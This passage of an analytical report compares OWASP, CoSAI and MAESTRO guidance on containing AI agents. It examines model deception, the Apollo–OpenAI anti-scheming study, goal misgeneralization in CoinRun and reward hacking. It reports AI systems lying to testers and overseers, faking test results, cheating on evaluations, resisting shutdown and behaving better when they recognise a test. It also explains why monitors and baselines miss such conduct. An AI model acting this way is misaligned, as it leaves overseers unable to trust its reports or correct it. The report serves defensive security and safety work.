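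An alignment approach would involve finding out why the model treated the supplier as an appropriate recipient of the summary, and trying to change what the model had learned. None of the eight controls does this. OWASP names a poorly performing model as a trigger, but its entry does not recommend choosing a better model, evaluating the model's behaviour or retraining it. The testing it does recommend is for security flaws in the application's software.

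The entry therefore treats misbehaviour by containing it, but this approach is limited because agency is excessive only in relation to a task. If the employee had asked for an assistant that answers suppliers' emails, the assistant would need the power to send, and a disastrous reply would not be a result of excessive agency. Approval and recipient rules would still apply, but removing the power to send would no longer be an option.

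### Tool misuse, inherited privileges and least agency

Two entries in the Agentic Top 10 address this problem in systems that plan and act. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways. The security company Snyk's training page *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* explains that an agent can do this without exceeding its permissions, for instance because its plan was flawed. ASI02 therefore includes cases that the word "excessive" does not cover.

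ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, concerns the authority an agent holds. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a managing agent that gives its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job, and agents that keep credentials in memory where later sessions can misuse them. Suppose an agent uses an administrator's credential to reset a director's password in the morning and still holds that credential when it updates a staff directory in the afternoon. A mistake in the afternoon task could then affect far more than the directory.

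Security vendors disagree about which entry succeeds excessive agency. Fidelis Security reports that OWASP presents ASI02 as the agentic evolution of excessive agency, and gives the example of a support bot that should only look up orders but can issue refunds because its access token is too broad. PointGuard AI says the same of ASI03. Both descriptions make sense, because an overly broad token is a problem both of what the tool can do and of whose authority it uses.

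The sources differ more on whether an attacker is involved. When OWASP (2025) launched the list, it presented tool misuse and privilege abuse as examples of how attackers can subvert agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also includes ambiguous prompts among the causes of tool misuse (ASI02) and describes agents "unintentionally" reusing or leaking access under privilege abuse (ASI03). This wider reading is more useful to a developer because the remedy for accidents and attacks is largely the same. Fidelis Security recommends narrow permissions for each tool, confirmation before destructive actions, and a sandbox that can contact only approved addresses, all of which can limit both.

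The Agentic Top 10 also promotes "least agency", which adds to least privilege a limit on how much a system may decide for itself. Under least agency, a company that resets passwords by the same four steps every time would ask whether ordinary software could do the job before using even an agent with very narrow permissions.

### CoSAI's principles and the invoice agent

CoSAI (2025) reaches a similar position through system design. It explains what its three principles require in practice, and each principle goes beyond OWASP's entry in some respect.

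- **Human-governed and accountable:** People set the rules, including actions that are always off limits and levels of risk that trigger a review. The model's producer, the agent's developer, the operator of the service and its users agree in advance who answers for what.
- **Bounded and resilient:** The agent has access only to the data, tools and computing capacity that its purpose requires. Its designers also decide beforehand how it should fail, for example by halting or by falling back to a few predictable functions.
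- **Transparent and verifiable:** The system records inputs, plans, tool use and outputs, and its operators can check where its components came from.

CoSAI argues that nobody can predict exactly what path an agent will take, so it treats containment as a precondition for governance. Beyond containment, it asks for continuous validation that a system stays aligned with its intended purpose. But it lists techniques for verifying alignment in real time among the areas that still need critical research. A company can follow the advice on permissions today, but some of the methods it would need to follow the advice on alignment do not yet exist.

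CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) explains how to put the principle of bounded systems into practice. An agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's account, and should hold no standing privileges. Instead, it should receive a short-lived credential for a particular task. When the agent works for somebody, the credential should name both of them, so that each system along the way can check what each is allowed to do. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second agent may receive fewer permissions than the first, but never more.

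CoSAI follows an invoice-processing agent through these steps. The agent can read invoices and purchase orders, and it can trigger small payments by itself. The payment service, which is conventional software, decides whether each payment goes ahead. In CoSAI's sample rule it allows a payment only if all of these hold:

- the request comes from the invoice agent, acting for an accounts payable analyst;
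- the amount is 5,000 or less;
- the supplier is on the approved list;
- the risk score is below 70.

The service blocks a payment to an unknown company, whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has invented the supplier. If the agent misreads a decimal point and takes an invoice for 700 as 7,000, the service stops the payment because it exceeds the limit. But if the agent reads an invoice for 480 as 4,800, the payment meets every condition and the company overpays an approved supplier by 4,320.

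Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads the group behind the paper, acknowledged this kind of gap in CoSAI's announcement, *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026). He said that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

Some of the paper's stronger safeguards do little about such errors. For agents that need higher assurance, CoSAI wants the identity tied to a signed record of the exact code and model, so that the agent loses its high-impact powers if someone swaps the model. This is a good defence against tampering, but the model that misread the decimal point is the approved one, so it passes the check.

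### Why containment needs no diagnosis

The main argument for containment is that it works before anyone understands the failure. Researchers may argue for months over whether an agent misread a request, followed a hidden instruction or pursued a goal it picked up in training. A limit on what the agent's credentials let it do applies in all three cases, and a company can set such a limit even for a model it rents.

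Permissions are also easy to test. An engineer can log in with the agent's credential, try to delete a file and see whether the system refuses. No comparably short test can show that a model will never try to delete one. Michael Bargury of Zenity argued in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition that the failure shows up in what an agent does, so the work is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it ...".

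CoSAI's paper offers some support for the claim that one set of controls can address many causes of failure. It opens its account of the risks with four failure scenarios, and only the first, in which prompt injection compromises an invoice agent, mentions an attack. In the others, a support agent combines its tools in an unforeseen way and sends out sensitive records, a software operations agent makes unapproved changes with an engineer's credentials, and an analytics agent accidentally carries one customer's data into another's work. CoSAI says the paper does not cover how developers train models, and it places safety and hallucinations outside the coalition's scope, but its controls still apply to many accidents. However, the scenarios are illustrations, and CoSAI does not report how often its controls would have stopped real cases.

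### Harm within granted permissions

Limiting what a system can do also makes it less useful. An assistant that cannot send email cannot reply to messages, and a payment agent that cannot make payments can only fill in forms. CoSAI accepts this and warns against constraining agents so much that they become ineffective. The controls work best when a system has far more power than its job requires, as in the original mailbox example, and less well when the job itself requires the dangerous action.

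A company can sometimes narrow the remaining gap by having the conventional software check more. In CoSAI's example, the agent compares each invoice with the purchase order. If the payment service also made that comparison independently, it would find an order for 480 and reject a payment of 4,800, however the agent had arrived at that figure. This works because the purchase order gives the correct amount.

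Many tasks have no such record to compare against. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* (2026) describes a support agent that may use customer records, a knowledge base and email. Every query it makes is permitted, but it causes harm by combining the answers into sensitive insights that no single source would have revealed. Suppose one system shows that a customer has moved to a cheaper plan, another that she has changed her delivery address, and a third that she has asked to remove a name from the account. An agent might infer a divorce and mention it in an email to the former husband.

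CoSAI's identity paper suggests a partial remedy. Once an agent has handled sensitive data, a policy could mark the agent as "tainted" and bar it from outside services until someone clears the mark. This would stop many leaks if someone had labelled the data as sensitive, but in the example above, each fact might not seem sensitive enough to label. CoSAI calls this the semantic mosaic effect and lists it as an unsolved problem in its announcement.

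The second unsolved problem the announcement lists is how to judge what an agent is actually trying to accomplish and grant or refuse access accordingly. Yet the identity paper recommends considering intent in access decisions, and gives the example of a credential marked with the intent "process_invoice". With such a label, a system could refuse to let an agent whose stated task is processing invoices read personnel files. But the label records the declared purpose, so an agent that has misunderstood its task or drifted from it may carry the same label as one that has not. Checking the label against what the agent is actually doing would require the method that CoSAI says is missing.

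### When people approve too much

Human approval seems to fill these gaps, since a person can notice the odd figure or the tactless email that no rule anticipated. In OWASP's mailbox example, one of the three remedies is for the user to review every drafted message and press "send". CoSAI is more sceptical, warning that heavy reliance on human intervention slows agents down and leads to "control fatigue", which turns a safeguard into "security theater". The claim is plausible, but CoSAI bases it on experience and gives no measurements of how quickly reviewers tire or how much they miss.

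In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 200 payments a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so it proposes one faulty payment every five working days. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each proposal reviews for 100 minutes a day, or more than eight hours for every fault. Nearly every proposal is correct, so the clerk has little reason to stay alert. A more reliable agent makes this worse, because faults become rarer and the clerk has more reason to trust it.

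CoSAI would have people set the limits in advance and step in only for high-risk or unusual events. In the invoice example, only larger payments need a person's approval. OWASP similarly recommends approval only for high-impact actions, though the mailbox remedy it uses to illustrate this rule is stricter and requires reviewing everything.

Selective review lets small errors through. If only the largest 5% of payments go to the clerk, the daily load falls from 200 to ten, which leaves time to compare each one with the order. But if errors are spread evenly, 19 out of 20 faulty payments never reach the clerk. The company has to set the threshold low enough that it can afford those errors, and a cap on the day's total would limit the combined loss from a run of them.

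A gateway failure can also send a lot of work back to human reviewers at once. For highly capable agents, CoSAI requires the gateways that enforce access rules to block requests when the gateways themselves fail, and it suggests sending the work to people or halting the agent. If the company sends the work to people, the clerk who was checking ten payments a day suddenly has 200 again, when something has already gone wrong. Halting the agent delays the payments, but it does not rely on a tired clerk to catch the next mistake.

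## Deception by the model

A clerk who approves an agent's payments usually works from the agent's summary of each one. If the summary is false, even an alert clerk can approve a bad payment. An attacker can manipulate the model into writing a false summary, but the model can also mislead the clerk without an attacker if doing so helps it complete its task.

### Who deceives whom

In its taxonomy of agent threats, OWASP uses words such as "deceptive" and "manipulation" for three different situations. An attacker may deceive the model, for instance by repeating a false pricing rule until a travel-booking agent stores in its memory that charter flights are free. An attacker may also use the model to deceive a person. In one of OWASP's examples, a hidden instruction makes an office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant wires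 the money. Finally, the model may mislead people to pursue an objective of its own, without anyone telling it to.

| Who deceives whom | Entries |
|---|---|
| An attacker deceives the model | ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack), T1 (Memory Poisoning), T2 (Tool Misuse), T6 (Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation) |
| An attacker uses the model to deceive people | T15 (Human Manipulation), most of ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) |
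| The model deceives people for its own objective | T7 (Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors), part of ASI09, part of ASI10 (Rogue Agents) |

When a model misleads someone on its own, there may be no hostile email or poisoned memory entry to find. An investigator can then examine only the model's conduct and any record of its reasoning.

OWASP's early lists did not make these distinctions. Trend Micro, a security company, complained that the LLM Top 10 of the time "doesn't deal with causality", meaning whether an attack is intentional. Trend Micro's own account of misalignment has a similar gap, since it names prompt injection, model poisoning, the supply chain, and insecure outputs or plugins as possible causes, but not what a model learns in ordinary training.

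In the Replit incident, a coding agent produced false test results to hide a failure. OWASP's taxonomy files the incident under supply chain attacks, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite it as an example of ASI10.

### T7 has two definitions

T7 is OWASP's most direct treatment of deception by a model, and OWASP defines it twice in the same document. The summary table describes agents that carry out harmful or disallowed actions through deceptive reasoning or because they misinterpret their goals. They develop these strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP distinguishes this from hallucination because the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning, while hallucination is closer to random error.

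The second definition appears in the step-by-step guide for finding the threats relevant to a system. Under this definition, the behaviour occurs "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or exploit a model's tendency to get around constraints to reach its goals. A team that read only this definition could find no attacker and conclude that T7 did not apply.

OWASP's five scenarios fit the first definition better, since none of them mentions an attacker:

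- A stock-trading agent puts profit targets above ethical and regulatory limits, and makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials.
- An agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment.
- In a military simulation, a drone reportedly treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission, with lethal results.
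- An agent obtains confidential information about a merger and trades on it illegally.

Only the CAPTCHA scenario clearly describes deception. The trading agent and the drone break rules or cause harm, but OWASP does not describe them as misleading anyone. An agent that manipulates availability targets might mislead the people who rely on them, depending on how it does so.

The drone story is also weak evidence. It came from a talk by a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, who later said the Air Force had never run such a simulation and he had been describing a thought experiment. The insider-trading scenario has a firmer basis because it resembles a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In that experiment, GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio, traded on a tip it had reason to think was illegal, and then often gave its manager a false explanation.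 OWASP's version keeps the illegal trade but omits the false explanation, which was the deceptive part.

Putting deception and rule-breaking in one entry is a practical problem because they need different controls. A transaction limit can stop a forbidden trade whether or not the agent is honest about it, but detecting a lie about a permitted trade requires some other source of information.

### The controls for T7

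OWASP lists mitigations for T7 both in the summary table and in a playbook that also covers goal manipulation and missing audit trails. The table below combines the mitigations from both.

| Where it acts | Mitigation | Weak point if the model conceals its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Enforce policy restrictions and limit access to tools | Does not stop false statements |
| Authority | Require human confirmation for high-risk actions | The person may rely on the model's account |
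| Authority | Stop the agent from adjusting its objectives beyond set limits | The stated objective may stay the same while the conduct changes |
| Run time | Check that behaviour fits the agent's role and goals, and is consistent | The model may behave consistently whenever someone is checking |
| Run time | Use another model to verify truthfulness | Needs reliable information to check against |
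| Run time | Count the agent's requests to change its goals | A covert departure requires no request |
| Run time | Filter manipulated responses and flag attempts to influence people | A plain false statement may not look manipulative |
| Run time | Keep tamper-proof logs and watch for anomalies | The log may preserve a false statement accurately |
| Run time | Track human overrides, and refusals that later turn into approvals | Misses cases where the reviewer believed the model at once |
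| Model | Train it to recognise and refuse harmful tasks | The task may be harmless and only the method harmful |
| Model | Test it with adversarial red teaming | The model may recognise the test |

None of these controls filters the model's input, even though one of OWASP's two definitions attributes the deception to prompt injection. The controls fit the other definition, which involves no attacker. They also include training, which Sotiropoulos's summary for the Agentic Top 10 leaves out.

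OWASP words the training control too narrowly to cover its own scenarios. Solving a CAPTCHA or managing a portfolio is not a harmful task that a model should refuse, but a model can deceive people while doing it, so the training would also have to cover honesty during ordinary work. OWASP acknowledges that the threat is at an early stage and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some work on it.

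Forrester's *Gone Rogue?* responds to reports from Apollo and another research group, Palisade, that models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had refused shutdown, sabotaged code and lied to testers. Forrester argues that the models lack intent and did what flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions had led them to do. That is a reasonable argument against calling a model malevolent, but a clerk who approves a payment because of a false summary loses the same money whether or not the model meant to deceive. If training is the cause, controls designed only to detect attackers are also harder to justify.

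### ASI09 and misplaced trust

ASI09 concerns people who trust an agent too much. The agent's fluent explanations can make it seem like a human expert, and users then approve actions without checking them independently. *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, by the security training company SecureFlag, attributes the exploitation of this trust to attackers or unsafe designs. Aikido, another security company, attributes it to attackers or misaligned agents. Aikido's wording covers a model that misleads users for its own objective, whereas SecureFlag's could describe an honest model with a badly designed interface.

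In both of SecureFlag's scenarios, a person approves the harmful action. In the first, a poisoned invoice makes a finance assistant recommend an urgent payment, and the manager accepts the assistant's explanation without checking the bank details. In the second, a coding assistant suggests a professional-looking "quick fix", and the user pastes in a command that steals source code or installs a backdoor. The log may then record only an authorised person's approval, which makes the agent's part hard to see.

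T15 in OWASP's taxonomy describes a similar threat but assumes that an attacker has compromised the agent. Its mitigations include restricting the agent's tools, limiting its ability to show links and having another model check its responses. Limiting links would stop many phishing attempts, but it wouldn't stop an agent from falsely reporting that a backup succeeded.

Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* quotes nine controls from OWASP's ASI09 entry and applies them to Biotrackr, a personal project that answers questions about health data. Some of these controls act on the user's judgement, which is not among the four places where this report has located controls so far.

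| Control in ASI09 | Where it acts | If the model itself misleads the user |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step approval for risky actions and sensitive data | Authority | Helps if the approver has independent information |
| Tamper-proof logs | Run time | Allow a later comparison of words and actions |
| Monitoring of data exposure and risky actions over time | Run time | May reveal a pattern, but not a single false claim |
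| A way to report suspicious conduct, leading to review or lockdown | Run time | Requires a user who already has doubts |
| Oversight and confidence labels that vary with risk | Authority and the user | Helps if the label does not come from the model |
| Verifiable sources, with a block on actions that lack them | Authority | Exposes invented data, but not a slanted reading of real data |
| A preview that cannot change anything | Authority | Helps if it shows the actual action |
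| Visual warnings, unemotional language and staff training | The user | Encourages doubt without showing which answer is false |
| Comparison of actions with approved workflows | Run time | Catches a skipped step, but not a false report after the right steps |

None of the nine measures changes the model. Several can still help when there is no attacker, especially the preview. If a payment screen takes the account number and amount directly from the pending transaction, the clerk can see what will be paid and to which account, regardless of what the agent has written about it.

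Velida's application, Biotrackr, makes a simple and useful check possible. All 12 of its tools can only read data, and the system records which tools it called for each answer. If it gives a specific step count without having called any tool, Velida says, it has almost certainly made the number up. The check doesn't depend on knowing the model's motives. However, Biotrackr does not yet raise an alert when this happens, and the log records the names of the tools but not the values they returned, so the check would miss a model that calls the right tool and then misreports the result.

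This also limits OWASP's last control, under which developers look for unusual sequences of actions that may indicate "possible deception or drift". The vendor PointGuard AI goes further in *OWASP ASI09*, claiming that its product's divergence detection exposes manipulated explanations before users approve them. Comparing actions with a plan can do this only if the actions depart from the plan, so it would miss an agent that follows every approved step and then describes the outcome falsely.

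OWASP's advice on explanations is inconsistent. For ASI09, it wants users who report suspicious conduct to see a plain-language summary of the risks, "not model-generated rationales". Yet the taxonomy's playbook on human oversight recommends AI-assisted explanations to help reviewers decide faster, which would also give a misleading model more influence over the decision. The playbook suggests using mechanistic explainability, the study of a model's internal workings, to produce explanations at scale. That could make reviewers less dependent on the model's own words, but OWASP gives no procedure for it.

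### The nearest equivalents in CoSAI and MAESTRO

CoSAI's risk map includes an entry on rogue actions, which covers an agent's unintended actions, whether accidental or malicious. The entry does not require an attacker, so it would apply to an agent that hides a file deletion. It fits less well when an agent's false statement leads a person to delete files, because the entry focuses on the agent's actions.

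MAESTRO, the CSA threat-modelling method that OWASP recommends teams consider, lists a closely related threat called evasion of detection in its evaluation and observability layer. The threat concerns agents designed to avoid triggering alerts. The wording suggests that somebody built the agent to hide, although a team could extend it to a model that learned concealment in training. Neither entry addresses the false belief itself as directly as T7 does.

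### What the anti-scheming study found

The most relevant test of the controls for T7 comes from outside the three consortia, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025. The study defines "scheming" as secretly pursuing misaligned goals. Since hidden goals are hard to observe, the researchers measured covert actions instead, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

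The researchers used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. In this case, the principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which they made very different from the training tasks to test whether the model had learned a general habit or only how to behave in familiar situations.

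The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that training can change the behaviour T7 describes, and a provider could act on it. The remaining rate still matters for a system that acts often, because at 0.4% a model would act covertly about 40 times in 10,000 comparable situations. Everyday work probably contains fewer such situations, because the researchers designed the environments to bring covert behaviour out. They still found misbehaviour in further red teaming.

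The models' written reasoning often showed evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognised that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that part of the drop from 13% to 0.4% came from models recognising the tests. The size of that part is unclear, so a company may not see the same drop in actual use.

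### Checking a system that can recognise the check

Ordinary quality control relies on checked work being representative of unchecked work. If an invoice agent misreads one decimal point in 1,000, an auditor who samples invoices at random will find roughly that error rate, because the agent makes the same mistakes whether or not it is being audited. If a system recognises an audit and behaves better during it, the results no longer represent its unaudited work.

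Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real but only 0.1% of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. These invented figures show how large the effect can be.

| Setting | Calculation | Covert actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% | About 0.6% |
| Real use | 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 0.1% | About 9.5% |

The tests understate the problem by a factor of 16. Running ten times as many would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Only tests that the model cannot tell from real work, or evidence from real work, would correct it.

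OWASP's consistency checks have the same weakness. A second model compares an agent's behaviour across similar tasks and may detect a lapse, but the agent's record will look consistent if it behaves well in every task that appears to be monitored. Comparing its behaviour in obvious and disguised tests would be more informative, because a large difference would be a warning sign.

Monitoring live work avoids part of this problem, but SC Media reports OWASP's warning that rogue agents may behave deceptively while each of their actions appears legitimate. Detection is also harder when deception is rare. If an agent wrote 100,000 reports, 100 of them misleading, a truthfulness checker that caught 90% of the misleading reports and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would flag 90 misleading reports and 999 honest ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be correct, so a reviewer would have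 good reason to start dismissing alarms.

Reading a model's reasoning could help detect deception, because a model may write down a plan that its actions do not reveal. T7 relies on this when it recommends looking for inconsistencies between a model's outputs and its expected reasoning. The anti-scheming researchers also depended on readable reasoning, both to train the models and to find evaluation awareness. They warned that this method becomes less dependable as models' reasoning moves away from standard English. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had decreased, which means that observers are less likely to spot misconduct by reading it. A company whose main defence against deception is reading the model's reasoning would need to reconsider that defence when it changes models.

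### Controls that do not depend on intent

Supporters of layered security can reasonably reply that many controls can limit the effects of deception without detecting it. For example, if a coding agent claims that all tests passed, the release system can run the tests itself and reject the code if they fail.

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange, recommends monitoring the order of an agent's tool calls and its total resource use, with limits that apply across the whole sequence, and adding human checkpoints before irreversible steps. To find agents that may be colluding, it suggests watching for approvals split among them and for access to decoy resources that no legitimate task would require.

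A decoy can be effective because opening it is suspicious whatever the agent's reason. Evaluation awareness could weaken this control as well, if the agent learns to recognise decoys. But an agent that cannot tell decoys from real files risks detection every time it accesses files it should not, including when nobody is testing it.

The layers have to use separate evidence. Suppose an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If both rely on the same false summary written by the agent, a summary that fools one is likely to fool the other, and the combined miss rate could approach 10%. A company can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the transaction record or the code change itself.

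Some decisions leave little to verify independently. If a manager asks an agent which of two suppliers is more reliable, the agent can favour one by leaving out unfavourable facts, even if every source it cites is genuine. Limits on the agent's tools and permissions would not prevent this, because the manager signs the contract personally. A review of the agent's actions would find only some searches and a well-written answer. To find the missing facts, the manager would have to do the research the agent was supposed to save them.

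## Wrong goals without an attacker

A model that learned the wrong goal in training may stay within its permissions, report every step truthfully and still produce a result that nobody wanted. The standard demonstration uses a small video game, where researchers could see what an agent did and knew exactly what they had rewarded it for.

### The coin experiment

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and tries to collect a coin while dodging obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable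 place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, uses two reward functions to describe the problem. The true reward, R, is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. The other, R′, is 1 when the agent first reaches the right end of the level.

- On the training levels, R = R′, because the coin is at the right end.
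- On levels with the coin elsewhere, R and R′ can differ.

The reward R was correct every time the agent received it. But an agent that aimed only for the right-hand end of the level would have earned just as much, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. More practice on the same kind of level does not help. The agent in the 2023 paper trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and still ran past the coin.

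Langosco and colleagues counted agents that die or get stuck as failures of capability, separate from goal misgeneralization. An agent with a misgeneralized goal still clears the obstacles skilfully, but in pursuit of the wrong goal. In an office, such an agent could do far more harm than one that stalls.

The failure can be hard to see in a score. With the coin in random positions, the agent in the 2023 paper collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin. The researchers thought the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having learned to look for coins.

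More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents, changing how often the coin was placed at random, and the agents misgeneralized less as the variety increased. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that quite limited variety could be enough. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But designers have to suspect that the coin's position matters before they can vary it, and this is much harder in a job with hundreds of regularities that nobody has written down than in a game with one coin.

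### Three reasons for deleting the backups

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary of OWASP's entry on rogue agents, describes an agent meant to minimise costs that deletes a company's production backups because that saves the most. This is reward hacking, but the same deletion could have other causes.

| Cause | How it leads to the deletion | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
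| Goal hijack | An attacker hides an instruction to delete backups in a file that the agent reads | Keep the instruction out, or train the model to ignore it |
| Reward hacking | The agent's score depends only on the bill, and deleting backups lowers the bill | Include the cost of lost data in the score |
| Goal misgeneralization | In training, every old copy was redundant, so trainers rightly rewarded the agent for deleting old copies, and it learned to delete them everywhere | Train on cases where the company still needs some old copies |

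The same command would appear in the log in each case, and denying the account permission to delete backups would block it. But each cause needs a different remedy. Filtering out hostile instructions doesn't correct a badly chosen score, and choosing a better score wouldn't prevent goal misgeneralization, because the trainers' feedback was already correct.

### Language models that cheat on tests

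The coin agents learned from scratch on one kind of level. A language model trains on a huge variety of text and tasks, which should rule out many simple confusions between goals. But it also has to work in far more situations than its developers can check.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that every frontier model it tested cheated during cybersecurity evaluations, according to a 2026 article published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The models searched for solutions they were not supposed to have, probed the systems running the evaluation, and did not reliably admit it when asked. The article calls this reward hacking and explains the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the same way.

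The explanation fits if the models were sometimes rewarded for cheating during training. If cheating was never possible in training, every reward for passing a test went to a genuine solution, but the models could still have learned to aim for a pass and would then cheat when given the opportunity. That would be goal misgeneralization, with the passing score corresponding to the right-hand wall in CoinRun. The institute's finding, as the article reports it, is compatible with both explanations, and a provider would need to examine its training records to tell them apart. The provider has to repair the scoring if it was faulty, or train on a wider range of situations if it was sound.

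### Compromised or misaligned

ASI10, Rogue Agents, is the OWASP entry closest to these cases. According to PointGuard AI, it covers the loss of "behavioral integrity once divergence begins", while other entries cover the initial intrusion. Prompt injection, goal hijack or supply chain tampering can start the divergence. Examples include agents that seem compliant while pursuing hidden objectives, agents that collude or copy themselves, and reward hacking.

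Commentators disagree about which agents count as rogue. Auth0, which sells login software, describes them as compromised agents, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls them "compromised or malicious". TechRepublic and Aikido write "compromised or misaligned". A team using the narrower description could investigate the deleted backups, find no sign of an intruder and decide that ASI10 did not apply.

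OWASP's announcement of the list supports the wider reading. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write there that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and they place this behaviour under ASI10. The cost-cutting agent also supports this reading, because nobody has compromised it and it is not trying to harm the company. The announcement is a summary and does not define the term, so a stricter reading could still require an intruder, but it would then be hard to explain why the entry includes reward hacking.

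Even sources that use the narrower definition do not always keep to it. Snyk's training lesson *Rogue agents* defines such agents as "malicious or compromised" and then compares them to the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, a faulty software deployment set off old code in the firm's automated trading system, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. There was no outside attacker, and every trade was technically valid.

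OWASP's guidelines for ASI10 rely on containment and monitoring. They include signed logs, which make later tampering visible, and trust zones, which restrict communication between groups of agents so that operators can shut off one group and keep the rest running. They also include watchdog agents that check what other agents do and kill switches that stop an agent quickly.

Snyk explains how some of these would work in practice. An operator who stops an agent should save its memory, recent tool calls and the contents of its context window, because otherwise investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent drifted or was compromised. Kill switches also become harder to use as other agents come to rely on an agent's output, because removing the agent then breaks more of the company's work, even though its permissions have not grown.

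### When the baseline is wrong

An agent can drift only if it was behaving properly at some earlier time. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation software, has turned a version of OWASP's list into controls. Under these controls, developers record a baseline of the agent's goal, its usual patterns of tool use and the properties that should never change, then set alerts for departures from it. LatticeFlow appears to place this monitoring under goal hijack, where it makes sense because the agent was presumably doing its job before the attack.

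The same control would fail on the coin agent. Suppose a team records the agent's behaviour on 1,000 training levels, where it finishes at the right-hand wall almost every time, and then deploys it on levels with the coin in the middle. The agent still runs to the wall, so the monitor detects no drift even though the agent has the wrong goal. If the team replaced it with an agent that had learned the intended goal, the new agent would stop in the middle of the level and set off an alarm.

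Snyk illustrates the same problem with a story about an agent called Indexer, which scans and ranks internal documents for a company's search engine. After months of good work, Indexer reads a planted document that describes engagement as the best sign of value. It begins to rank documents by how much people use them, and rarely opened ones such as security advisories disappear from the search results. Investigators later find no exploit or policy violation. One of Snyk's remedies is to monitor the mix of documents in the results, so that an alert goes off if security advisories suddenly stop appearing.

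Suppose there was no planted document and the model had learned during training to equate relevance with popularity. The advisories would have been missing from the first day, so the alert would have no sudden drop to detect, and a baseline recorded in the first month would include the gap as normal.

The same Snyk lesson recommends regularly checking whether documents that the company knows to be important can still be found. This remedy would still work because it compares the search results with what the company needs, rather than with how Indexer behaved last month. Snyk also suggests occasionally showing people documents that the agent has ranked low, which could reveal a category that nobody thought to check.

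| Control | If the goal was wrong from the start |
|---|---|
| Signed logs | Preserve the evidence but do not show which actions were wrong |
| Trust zones and narrow permissions | Limit the damage as usual |
| Alerts on changes in behaviour | Stay silent, because the behaviour does not change |
| Watchdog agents | Help if they check results against an independent standard |
| Checks that important items are findable | Work for every item on the list |
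| Return to an earlier version | Fails if the earlier version uses the same model |
| Kill switch | Works once somebody has noticed the problem |

A watchdog built on the same model as the agent it monitors may share the agent's mistake. Two agents trained on the same CoinRun levels could both learn to head for the wall instead of the coin, and neither would flag the other's error. Snyk advises giving watchdogs a narrower scope, simpler reasoning and no power except to raise an alert. This advice is meant to stop the watchdogs themselves from drifting, but it also helps here, because a program that checks only whether the agent has collected the coin cannot make the agent's mistake.

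A written specification seems to avoid part of the problem, because people decide what it says. Snyk proposes extending an agent's manifest, a machine-readable description of its identity and tools, to state which inputs it should use and which outputs it should produce. The system would then stop Indexer from reading documents outside its approved repositories, even if its account had access to them and no attacker was involved. But Snyk acknowledges that a manifest cannot easily state which ways of ranking documents are acceptable, since harmful and useful rankings look alike from outside. It also says that declaring an agent's intent in a manifest is an emerging practice, not yet a mature standard.

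Comparing statements of the goal is less useful, because the coin agent's specification and the task its operator assigned would both read "collect the coin". The mismatch is between that wording and what the agent learned, and only the results can reveal it.

A company can look for that mismatch before deployment by changing the test conditions, as the researchers did when they moved the coin. The new firm could try the scheduling assistant, which learned to book early meetings, on a few calendars for people who prefer afternoons. This needs no access to the model's training. All of the trial users should prefer afternoons, because if half preferred mornings, an assistant that always booked eight o'clock would satisfy half of them and look moderately competent, as the coin agent did at 59%.

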